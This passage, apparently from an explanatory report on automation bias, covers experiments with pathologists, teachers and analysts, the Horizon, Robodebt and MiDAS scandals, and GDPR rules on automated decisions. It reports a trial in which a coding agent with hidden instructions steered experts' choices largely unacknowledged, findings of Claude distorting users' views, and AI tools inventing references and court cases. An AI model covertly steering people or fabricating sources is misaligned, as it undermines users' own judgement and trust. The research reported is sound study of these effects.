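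A benefits official is mostly in the same position as the students. Her employer has already chosen the software, checking takes time, and she seldom learns which flags were wrong. But she has professional judgement, and an obvious failure could turn her against the system. She might follow wrong flags for a year, then read in the newspaper about a family wrongly refused help and start rejecting correct flags.

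## How strong is the effect with today's AI systems?

Skitka's students had an aid that prompted them about gauges, and Dietvorst's participants had a statistical forecast. Current AI systems read medical images, draft reports and carry out whole analyses. In experiments, professionals who use these systems still rely on them too much, but the extent depends heavily on the task and on how researchers measure it. Several experiments also find that people reject good advice, or do better work with AI than without it.

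### Pathologists and a fallible estimate

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Some genetic tests work only if a sample has a minimum percentage of tumour cells. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above that minimum, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

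Each expert judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

With the AI's help, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

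To find out how often the AI did harm, the researchers used a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true figure. Then they looked for cases in which an expert was right without the AI, the AI was wrong, and the expert's second estimate was wrong too. For example, an expert might correctly say 20 per cent, see an AI estimate of 40 and change her answer to 30. They found 38 such cases among the 560 estimates the experts made with AI, or about 7 per cent.

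In another 29 cases, a correct AI estimate led an expert to correct a mistake. So when experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, they were wrong more often than right, even though their estimates were closer to the truth on average. The mean error may not show this, because a change of a few points affects the decision only when the estimate is near the threshold.

There were 19 of these reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the countdown seems to have made them worse. The experts' wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. This difference could be chance, because there were so few cases and the errors varied so widely, and the researchers did not test it for significance. Across all the images, experts moved further towards the AI's advice under the countdown. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1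 for adopting it, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

The 7 per cent figure may overstate the AI's influence. Estimates of cell percentages by eye are known to be inconsistent, and nobody in the study judged the images twice without AI, so some experts might have changed their minds anyway. In the first account of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues also observed that the experts were largely unwilling to adopt advice that contradicted their own judgement, whether or not the advice was right.

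### What is the 7 per cent a percentage of?

The pathology rate is a share of all the estimates that experts made with AI, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anybody. Other researchers use different denominators, and that choice can change the rate more than people's behaviour does.

Suppose a benefits official handles 1,000 files and her software is wrong about 100 of them. Alone, she would have decided 80 of those 100 correctly. She follows the software in 40 of the 80, and also in the 20 that she would have got wrong anyway. All of these rates describe her:

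| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overturned, out of all files | 40 / 1,000 | 4% |
| Correct judgements overturned, out of those where the software was wrong | 40 / 80 | 50% |
| Wrong outputs followed, out of all wrong outputs | 60 / 100 | 60% |

Rosbach and colleagues used the measure in the top row. The 65 per cent for Skitka's students belongs in the bottom row, so the two figures aren't comparable and don't show that pathologists in the 2020s are nine times as careful as students in the 1990s. The top measure also depends on the software's accuracy. If the supplier halved the number of errors, the official's 4 per cent would fall to about 2 per cent even if she remained just as deferential.

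Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11 per cent for the same kind of reversal. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made incorrect clinical judgements 26 per cent more likely. The 26 per cent is a change in risk, so it is consistent with the 7 per cent.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, took part in an analysis of 1.5 million everyday conversations with it. According to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, the researchers found signs that Claude was distorting a person's view of reality in one conversation in 1,300 and their actions in one in 6,000, or roughly 1,150 and 250 conversations in the sample. But the sample includes conversations such as recipe requests, which give a person little opportunity to surrender their judgement, so these rates are almost no guide to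 how people behave when Claude is wrong about something important.

### A harsh mark and a lenient mark

The pathology experiment had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether the experts would have followed a colleague's wrong estimate just as readily. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list that marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and others read that an AI system had. The teachers then gave the grade they thought the work deserved.

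The proposed grade was always wrong. In the harsh version, the work had four correct answers and deserved an 8, while in the lenient version it had one and deserved a 2. The researchers randomly assigned both the label and the version, and measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points away from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and 1.6 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22 per cent of the gap when teachers thought the grade was a colleague's. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Teachers were 1.9 points off if they thought the grade was a colleague's and 1.8 if they thought it was an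 AI's.

This is evidence against a general tendency to defer to machines more than to people. The teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague only when the grade was harsh. Most of their error was unrelated to AI, since they also left much of a colleague's mistake uncorrected, even with the correct answers marked in front of them. But the harsh grade is the case that resembles a wrongful refusal of housing support, and the AI label did make teachers' corrections of it worse.

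The teachers were slightly reluctant to let AI grade, rating their willingness at about −1 on average on a scale from −5 to +5. Like Skitka's students, they relied on a machine more than their stated attitudes would suggest.

Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers leave a strict AI's grade alone mainly because its strictness makes it seem competent. This explanation is less well supported than the main finding, because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grade and may have been justifying what they had done. The paper also reports that teachers thought human graders were more able than AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation. The extra deference appeared mostly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between some of these groups were uncertain.

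No real student's grade was at stake, and the only incentive was a donation of half a euro to charity for each completed survey. An official deciding on someone's rent might be more careful, but would not have a list of the software's wrong conclusions.

### Good advice that people reject

Professionals who resist bad advice may also resist good advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants overrode an AI in 30.5 per cent of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so about two thirds of their overrides were mistakes.

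The paper's analysis implies that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. If so, participants rejected about 28 per cent of its correct advice and followed about 61 per cent of its wrong advice, so the same people relied on it both too little and too much in the same task. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, they would have been right about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if they had accepted all of its advice.

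Expertise seems to affect which of the two failures is more likely. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research in which experts tended to discount good advice while novices tended to follow bad advice. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely than novices to ignore a correct AI, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. In the pathology results, too, experts with more years of experience moved less towards the AI's estimate. This caution protects patients when the AI is wrong, but it also means they benefit less from correct advice.

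The strongest evidence that professionals can still benefit from AI support comes from breast-cancer screening. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet the results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8 per cent, and the AI did not lead to more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, although this difference could be due to chance. Interim results showed that the AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

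The trial involved real patients and real disease on a scale that no experiment on automation bias approaches. Its results make it difficult to argue that human deference cancels out the benefits of a good system. They do not rule out deference, because the trial compared two ways of organising screening and did not examine what individual radiologists did when the AI was wrong. Some of the cancers missed in the AI group may have resulted from omission errors like those Skitka's students made.

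A hospital that looks only at average performance can also miss losses among its best readers. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an older study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six people are too few to support a general rule, and current systems are much better.

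The benefits of screening do not extend to every kind of expert work. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared ways of checking whether quantitative social science can be reproduced. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams that let the AI lead, but no better than teams without AI.

### When the output is fluent prose

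A flag on a benefits file contains one claim, which the official can check against a payslip. Suppose instead that an AI system writes a two-page summary of the file, with perhaps 20 statements about the applicant. Nearly all of them are correct, but the summary omits the medical certificate that would entitle him to a supplement. The official corrects a date, softens a sentence and bases her decision on the summary. She never accepts or rejects the AI's advice, because nobody has presented the summary to her as advice.

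This makes checking harder in several ways. If each of the 20 statements has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the summary contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

Nearly one summary in five would then contain a mistake, though an official who checked any single statement would almost always find it correct. The omission is even harder to catch because there is no sentence to check. The official may also feel that she has reviewed the text because she has edited it.

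Clumsy writing used to be a rough sign of careless work, but a language model can produce a wrong sentence that reads as well as a right one. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* argues that such errors do not prompt people to check, because nothing feels wrong. According to the essay, experts are somewhat safer because they can recognise an implausible answer. However, they can still miss errors that look plausible, as well as errors in parts of the text they are not thinking about.

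Fortune (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz, who leads a team at Columbia University that develops AI for healthcare, had grown used to having AI tools polish the grammar and formatting of his papers. One tool inserted a made-up reference, and he found out only when the journal asked him about the source. Topaz knew that language models invent references, but he had asked for help with his prose, so he had little reason to think that his bibliography had changed.

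Lawyers have made similar mistakes more publicly. In Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, the researcher Damien Charlotin estimates that around 350 to 400 court decisions a quarter deal with AI-invented material. Professional sanctions and opponents with every incentive to find mistakes have not ended the problem. The figure cannot be used to work out how often lawyers fail to check, because it covers only the inventions that somebody caught and the total number of filings that lawyers wrote with AI is unknown.

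Some evidence suggests that polish itself reduces checking. The technology news site The Decoder reports that, in Anthropic's analysis of nearly 10,000 conversations with Claude, users were less likely to look for errors when the output looked finished. Users who refined an answer over several exchanges questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often as those who did not, and pointed out missing context four times as often. However, users chose for themselves whether to refine an answer, and those who did may simply have been more careful people. The analysis also did not cover checking outside the conversation, such as when a user copied the text into a document and reviewed it there.

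Workplaces also influence whether people check AI output. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Axios adds that thorough checking can use up the time the AI saved.

### Approving the steps of an agent

Besides drafting text, AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as finding data, writing code and running an analysis. Anthropic examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that people mostly decided what to build while the agent decided how. In a statistical analysis or a benefits assessment, the choice of method can determine the result.

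In October 2026 Anthropic published a randomised trial of this effect. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) summarises the trial, and the full paper is *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. The researchers gave 50 professional analysts data from a fictional farming cooperative and asked whether it should expand or end an advisory programme for its members. The analysts worked with Claude Code and had to make four methodological choices before making a recommendation.

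In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the analysts had to decide whether to measure a farm's yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two statistical methods to use to compare farms, whether to assess all members or only those enrolled in the programme, and whether to give large farms more weight. Both options were defensible for each choice. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it.

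The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. A coin flip determined that option, so analysts who ignored the agent would have chosen it only half the time. The agent's influence was very large: analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Among analysts who had already taken a side, those whose agent disagreed with them were 53 percentage points more likely to switch than those whose agent agreed.

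The agent's effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices had already largely shaped that recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations using only the options the agent had favoured along the way, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

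An agent in the housing office could have the same effect. It might average the applicant's income over three months instead of twelve, count his irregular overtime and exclude a month of sick leave. The official approves each step because each is reasonable. The file then shows an income over the limit, and she refuses him. She makes that decision independently, but she bases it on a figure that the agent's choices produced, so asking her to think harder about the final decision would not help much.

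The analysts rarely acknowledged this influence. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar result from long before AI agents existed. Researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it.

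People who justify a choice normally give their reasons without saying who suggested them, so the 15 per cent is not necessarily evidence of self-deception. Some analysts may have considered the agent's argument and found it convincing. The trial cannot distinguish analysts who were persuaded from those who just went along with the agent, as Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge.

The trial also does not measure overreliance in the strict sense, because none of the agent's suggestions was wrong. By ordinary standards, the analysts did better work with the agent. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, against 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An organisation that cared only about avoiding serious flaws would want its analysts to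 use the agent.

The problem appears when many people use the same agent. If 20 research teams consult an agent with the same default preferences and reach the same conclusion, they seem to have confirmed it independently. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers warned of such false consensus. Creel and Hellman had a similar fear about lenders that share one score, but here every team believes it has exercised its own judgement.

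The effect may not be the same size in ordinary use. The analysts had no stake in the fictional cooperative, and an agent that was not told to favour an option might argue for it less persistently. The German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This is a minor flaw that could hardly explain a gap of 72 points.

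People kept more of their own judgement in a simpler setting. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven investment products. Each then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, chosen at random, and could revise the allocation. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37 per cent as much as the recommendations did. Four in five participants changed their allocation, typically moving about halfway to the recommendation.

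These savers had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and they saw it only once. The analysts worked with an agent that was doing most of the work, so rejecting its suggestion could mean redoing part of it. That may explain some of the contrast, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Does long use erode the skill needed to check?

Some researchers fear that AI will gradually produce reviewers who are attentive but cannot recognise a mistake. An official who has stopped opening files can start again if her manager gives her more time, but extra time will not help one who has forgotten how to assess a claim or never learned.

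A trial of software developers partly supports this fear. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's researchers found AI assistance could hinder learning during a coding task, but developers who asked conceptual questions or requested explanations could still learn effectively. The researchers linked this finding to oversight, because people need coding skills to check and debug AI-written code.

However, the task lasted one hour, and developers used a chat interface. The trial is evidence about acquiring a skill, not about losing one practised for years. The Decoder suggests that agents could have a worse effect because they require even less human involvement. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

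Anthropic (2025) also surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 in depth. They said AI was radically changing their work, and they expressed both hope and concern. Such accounts show what people worry about, but they are a poor measure of skill because someone who can no longer spot a certain kind of error is unlikely to notice the loss.

In the pathology study, more experienced experts relied less on the AI, and over half of the participants had more than 15 years in the field. They had gained that experience largely by judging samples themselves. A trainee who sees an AI estimate beside every image from her first day may reach 15 years of service without the same independence. The 44 per cent cut in reading in the Swedish trial also leaves radiologists with fewer images to practise on. The trial measured how well they performed with the AI, so it cannot show how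 well they would perform without it after a decade.

A convincing test of skill erosion would measure experienced professionals without the tool, let some of them use it for months or years, and then measure everyone without it again. A comparison group is essential because skills can also change with age, workload or a different mix of cases. The researchers would also have to test the skill needed to check the AI's output, which may differ from the skill the AI replaced. An official who can no longer calculate an entitlement by hand may still see at once that a payslip contradicts the system's flag. But a radiologist checking the AI's reading of a mammogram has no similar document to consult, so she must be able to read the image herself.

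## What happens when an institution treats computer output as fact?

The professionals in these experiments had little to lose by finding a mistake, but an institution may have a great deal to lose if it has already used a computer's output to collect money or win convictions. Public bodies in Britain, Australia and the American state of Michigan all kept acting on wrong output despite protests from the people it described.

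### Horizon and the missing money

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Horizon's supplier later became part of Fujitsu. The system recorded every transaction at a branch and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the subpostmaster who ran the branch counted less, Horizon showed a shortfall.

Some shortfalls were real, but bugs caused others. In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal adopted the findings of a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, who identified 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts and found evidence that 22 of them had. One witness, whom the Post Office had trusted to train other subpostmasters, described moving £2,000 from one terminal to another in the usual way and seeing it disappear from the system. The Post Office said this was impossible, but the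 judge believed the witness.

The Post Office was in a good position to check Horizon's figures, because Fujitsu kept a record of every keystroke in every branch and the Post Office had a contractual right to see it. Fraser thought the Post Office should have consulted this record whenever a subpostmaster disputed a figure. It relied on less dependable management data because the full record took time and money to obtain. Subpostmasters could not dispute a figure within Horizon, and when they telephoned a helpline to challenge a shortfall, the Post Office still treated it as an undisputed debt.

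A subpostmaster therefore had to prove that he was not responsible for a shortfall, without access to the records that might have shown it. Fujitsu could also alter a branch's data without his knowledge, and the change would look like his own. If he could not explain the shortfall, he had to pay it. Some subpostmasters borrowed the money. Others signed accounts they knew were false, because they could not open for the next trading period without declaring a balance.

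The Post Office also acted as a private prosecutor and brought this approach into the criminal courts. Having to disprove the computer is a burden even for someone appealing a benefits decision, but it is more serious in a criminal trial, where the prosecution is supposed to prove guilt. The Court of Appeal concluded that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof".

Josephine Hamilton rang the Horizon helpdesk 26 times between 2003 and 2006. The Post Office charged her with theft and false accounting over a shortfall of £36,644.89, although its own investigator had reported no evidence of theft. It agreed to drop the theft charge if she repaid the money and admitted false accounting without blaming the computer, and she pleaded guilty.

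Complaints began almost as soon as branches had the system. *Computer Weekly* reported on them in 2009, and two members of parliament wrote to the responsible minister. In 2012 the Post Office appointed outside investigators, who found that Horizon could be flawed from a user's point of view. A lawsuit by about 555 claimants proved decisive. It forced the Post Office and Fujitsu to produce internal documents and led to Fraser's judgments in 2019. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, holding that the defendants could not have had fair trials and that prosecuting them was an affront to the conscience of the court.

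According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. About 10,000 people were eligible for redress. The families of 13 people who took their own lives attributed the deaths to Horizon. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, could not determine whether Horizon caused the deaths, but considered it a real possibility.

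### The presumption that a computer works

English law once required proof that a computer was working before a court could rely on a document it had produced. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, whoever used such a document as evidence had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

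In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed repealing section 69. The Post Office (1995) supported a change, telling the Commission that the section was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Supporters of repeal told the UK Parliament that, because of advances in computing and networking, the section increasingly hindered both prosecution and defence, and that businesses had to spend time on certificates and send staff to court. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 without replacing it.

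Since 2000 the courts have instead presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. According to the official notes to the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999*, once such evidence exists, the party relying on the computer must prove that it was working. A subpostmaster therefore needed some evidence of a fault before the Post Office had to prove that the computer was working. This seems fair if both sides know equally little about the machine, but the best evidence was in Fujitsu's log of known errors. The Court of Appeal was not aware that the Post Office had disclosed any entry from that log in the 42 prosecutions before it.

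Christie (2023) argues in *The Law Commission and section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* that the Commission misunderstood or misrepresented the sources it cited for trusting computer evidence. Two of the three main experts the Commission relied on have confirmed that it misrepresented them. Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues object to both rules in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* because neither reflects how software behaves. A program can handle a million transactions correctly and lose the next one because two events happen in an unusual order. Asking whether the computer was working that day would not reveal this error, so a court needs to know whether the particular figure in front of it could be wrong.

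For this reason, section 69 would probably not have saved most of the subpostmasters. The Post Office would have needed somebody to vouch for Horizon, and it had a Fujitsu employee who ended most of his witness statements by declaring his full belief that Horizon accurately recorded all the data submitted to it. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that this man had known of at least two bugs and had not mentioned them. Many defendants also pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against them. The Court of Appeal based its decision on the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose, not on the presumption. But section 69 would at least have required the prosecutor to ask in every contested case whether the system was reliable, instead of waiting for the defendant to raise it.

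The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025) asked for views on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. The government proposed that any reform cover evidence generated by software, including accounting systems, fraud detection and AI. It would exclude breathalyser readings and evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. Excluding breathalysers is hard to defend, since they calculate their readings. The government also worried that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could delay cases, including those involving rape and fraud.

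The consultation closed in April 2025. The government promised to publish a summary of the responses, but none had appeared on the consultation's page by September 2026. The presumption therefore appears to still be in force in December 2026.

### Robodebt

Whereas Horizon sometimes made calculation errors, Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated correctly but drew a conclusion that did not follow from the results. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and their entitlement for that fortnight depended on those earnings. The tax office held annual earnings figures. Where the two did not agree and the person had not supplied other evidence, the software divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights.

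Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. The software spreads her annual income of 26,000 dollars evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives 1,000 dollars each. It therefore treats her as having concealed 1,000 dollars in every fortnight she claimed benefits, and she receives a demand for repayment.

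Before Robodebt, government compliance officers investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for records. The scheme removed most of that work and passed the rest to the people it wrote to. They had to find payslips or bank statements, sometimes from more than five years earlier and for jobs with employers that no longer existed. If they did not answer, or never got the letter, the government used the averaged figure and could take the money from their tax refunds.

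People complained publicly from late 2016, and in 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the scheme continued even though these claimants had won. It ended only after Deanna Amato, with the help of a legal aid organisation, took her case to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis.

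When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully demanded more than 1.7 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. The government had collected roughly 750 million of this and had to repay it. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further 475 million in compensation. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving demands.

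### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a system that checked unemployment benefit claims against employers' records to look for fraud by claimants. Like Robodebt, it could spread earnings evenly over a period, in this case a quarter, so that someone who had worked in January and claimed in March seemed to have been paid in both months. Unlike Robodebt, MiDAS then also made a finding of fraud against the person.

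Many of these decisions were meant to be issued without review by agency staff. MiDAS sent the claimant a short multiple-choice questionnaire about whether he had intentionally given false information. It often went to an online account that he had stopped using when he found work. If he did not reply within ten days, or chose certain answers, the system issued a finding of fraud. He then had to show on appeal that he had not meant to deceive, and many people learned of the finding only after the appeal deadline had passed. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest, and the agency could seize tax refunds and wages to collect it.

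Claimants' lawyers noticed the pattern and sued in 2015. The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings of fraud that summer, and later reviewed its decisions from the system's first two years:

| How the agency had found fraud | Findings | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

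The state refunded about 21 million dollars. After the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages for the violation of their rights, the state agreed in 2022 to pay another 20 million.

The second row of the table is the closest thing in these cases to a measurement of the effect of human review. The error rate was about half as high when a person took part. This may overstate the benefit, because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random. Staff may have received the cases in which the claimant had replied and given them information to use. Even when people took part, nearly half of the guilty findings were wrong.

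### Did anybody believe the computer?

All three institutions relied too much on computer output in the sense that matters to the people affected, because the output was wrong and a check well within the institution's power would have shown it. It is less clear that they trusted the output too much, since people can act on an output because they believe it or because it serves their purposes, whatever they believe. Some of those involved neither believed the output nor gained from it, but had no power to stop its use.

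The Post Office's documents contain evidence that staff sincerely trusted Horizon. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, its head of product and branch accounting, wrote a report for colleagues on the complaints about the system. He wrote that the Post Office remained satisfied that the money had gone missing through theft, and discussed an independent review only as a way of giving others "the same confidence that we have".

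But the same report shows that Ismay, who had no doubts about Horizon, still had a strong reason not to test it. He warned that a court would have to be told of any review. If the Post Office seemed to doubt its own system, he wrote, every prosecution would have to stop, and the Court of Appeal might ask about people already in prison. The Post Office did not commission an independent review until several years later.

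The earlier formula for when an official should override a flag also applies to an institution. Suppose the Post Office expected the penalty for admitting one Horizon error to be 50 times the penalty for wrongly pursuing one more subpostmaster, because the admission would reopen all the earlier cases. It would then have to be about 98 per cent sure that a shortfall was false before dropping the case. Ismay's report is some evidence that the Post Office expected unequal penalties.

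Other documents suggest more plainly that trusting Horizon was convenient for the Post Office. In the case of Seema Misra, another subpostmaster, staff resisted a defence request for data because the contract with Fujitsu limited the number of requests each year and further ones were expensive. An official marked an article about Horizon's reliability as sensitive because the defence might use it to blame the system. In 2013, after Clarke had advised staff to keep a central record of Horizon's faults, he heard that someone had ordered the shredding of minutes. The Tricot commission had predicted that users would have an interest in invoking the computer's authority, but not that an institution would go this far to protect it.

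The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office's own interests had influenced how it investigated and what it disclosed. It was not persuaded that the Post Office prosecuted to obtain compensation or confiscation orders, and it declined to decide whether any individual had genuinely believed in Horizon or had suppressed doubts. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry went somewhat further, finding that a number of senior and junior employees knew, or should have known, that the first version of Horizon could produce false losses. "Should have known" covers both employees who trusted Horizon too readily and those who ignored their doubts. The Inquiry will set out the evidence for this finding in later volumes. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, announced in July that the remaining five volumes were still some months from completion and would appear together. In mid-November,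 the Inquiry's home page still listed only the first.

Sincere and convenient reliance can also reinforce each other. After a jury convicted Misra in 2010, a Post Office lawyer hoped that the result would discourage other defendants from blaming Horizon. In January 2012 the board asked whether the criticism in the press had any substance, and part of the answer was that the Post Office had won every prosecution that used evidence of Horizon's integrity. A director who heard this might sincerely have become more confident in Horizon. Yet the Post Office had won partly by withholding what it knew, and many defendants had pleaded guilty to avoid prison. The inquiry has since received evidence of 50 to 60 people across the United Kingdom who were prosecuted but not convicted, although the claim made to the board may not have covered some of their cases.

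Whether staff further down the organisation believed Horizon's figures may hardly have mattered. Misra recalled that a trainer watched every transaction she made in her first week, and that discrepancies appeared every day. In the second week there was a shortfall of about £200. The trainer rang the helpline and followed its instructions, which doubled the shortfall, and then told her that they had to make up the missing money. If Misra's account is right, the trainer had seen Horizon produce a loss that nobody could explain and could still only treat it as a debt.

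Excessive trust in a computer explains even less of what happened with Robodebt. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law on benefits. The royal commission found that the proposal nevertheless reached the cabinet without a warning that legislation would be needed. The scheme promised large savings, and officials who later defended it had a reason not to ask for clearer advice. Some staff who handled the cases could see that the debts were wrong. Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, took her concerns to senior managers, who did not act on them. The computer mattered mainly because it let the government make a bad inference hundreds of thousands of times without an officer approving each one.

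The evidence from Michigan is thinner because the litigation there was mostly about fair procedure, not what officials thought. No official took part in the 40,195 automated findings, so any trust lay in the earlier choice to treat unanswered letters as evidence of fraud. Managers may have believed that honest people would reply, but they also had a reason not to examine that belief closely, since penalties brought the agency money. Where staff did take part, they may have deferred to the software, or they may have applied the agency's rules as their managers wanted.

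### What training could have changed

Suppose that in 2010 the Post Office had sent its investigators on an excellent course about automation bias. One of them then reads that a subpostmaster has rung the helpline 26 times, and wants to check the keystroke record before recommending a charge. She has to request it from Fujitsu, and colleagues object because the number of requests allowed each year is limited. If she gets the record and finds a bug, lawyers will have to consider telling defendants in other cases about it. Her scepticism would have been useful only if her employer had let her act on it. Taylor, in Australia, was sceptical without having taken such a course.

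Remedies aimed at individual psychology, such as training, can help people who would check the output if they remembered to, knew how, and were free to act on what they found, but they do little for staff who have no power to stop a decision. If an institution relies on the output for convenience, these remedies may do harm, because managers can point to the training as proof that staff exercise judgement. The Post Office changed its behaviour because a court could order it to hand over documents, and the Australian government changed its behaviour because of a lawsuit it expected to lose.

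The case for making people less credulous is stronger outside these institutions. Judges sentenced subpostmasters without knowing that the Post Office had withheld evidence. Neighbours shunned innocent people, and some subpostmasters trusted Horizon enough to suspect their own staff or relatives of stealing. None of them gained anything from believing the computer. But a judge who doubted Horizon would still have needed the error log to check whether she was right, and only the Post Office and Fujitsu could have provided it.

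## How does the law now tell whether a human really decided?

When Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed its fraud findings, it separated those made by software alone from those in which a person had taken some part. European data-protection law makes a similar distinction. If a computer alone makes a significant decision about someone, the law restricts the decision and entitles that person to an explanation and usually to a human review. If a human took a real part in the decision, the person affected has only the ordinary rights over their data. Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out how much a human must do before a decision no longer counts as made by a computer alone.

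### What article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the data subject. Article 15 of the 1995 Directive also required the processing to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of the data subject. Article 22 drops that condition and mentions profiling only as one kind of automated processing. This helps the housing applicant, whose claim under the Directive was doubtful because of the condition. Some doubt remains because the GDPR's preamble still describes the rule as covering decisions that evaluate personal aspects.

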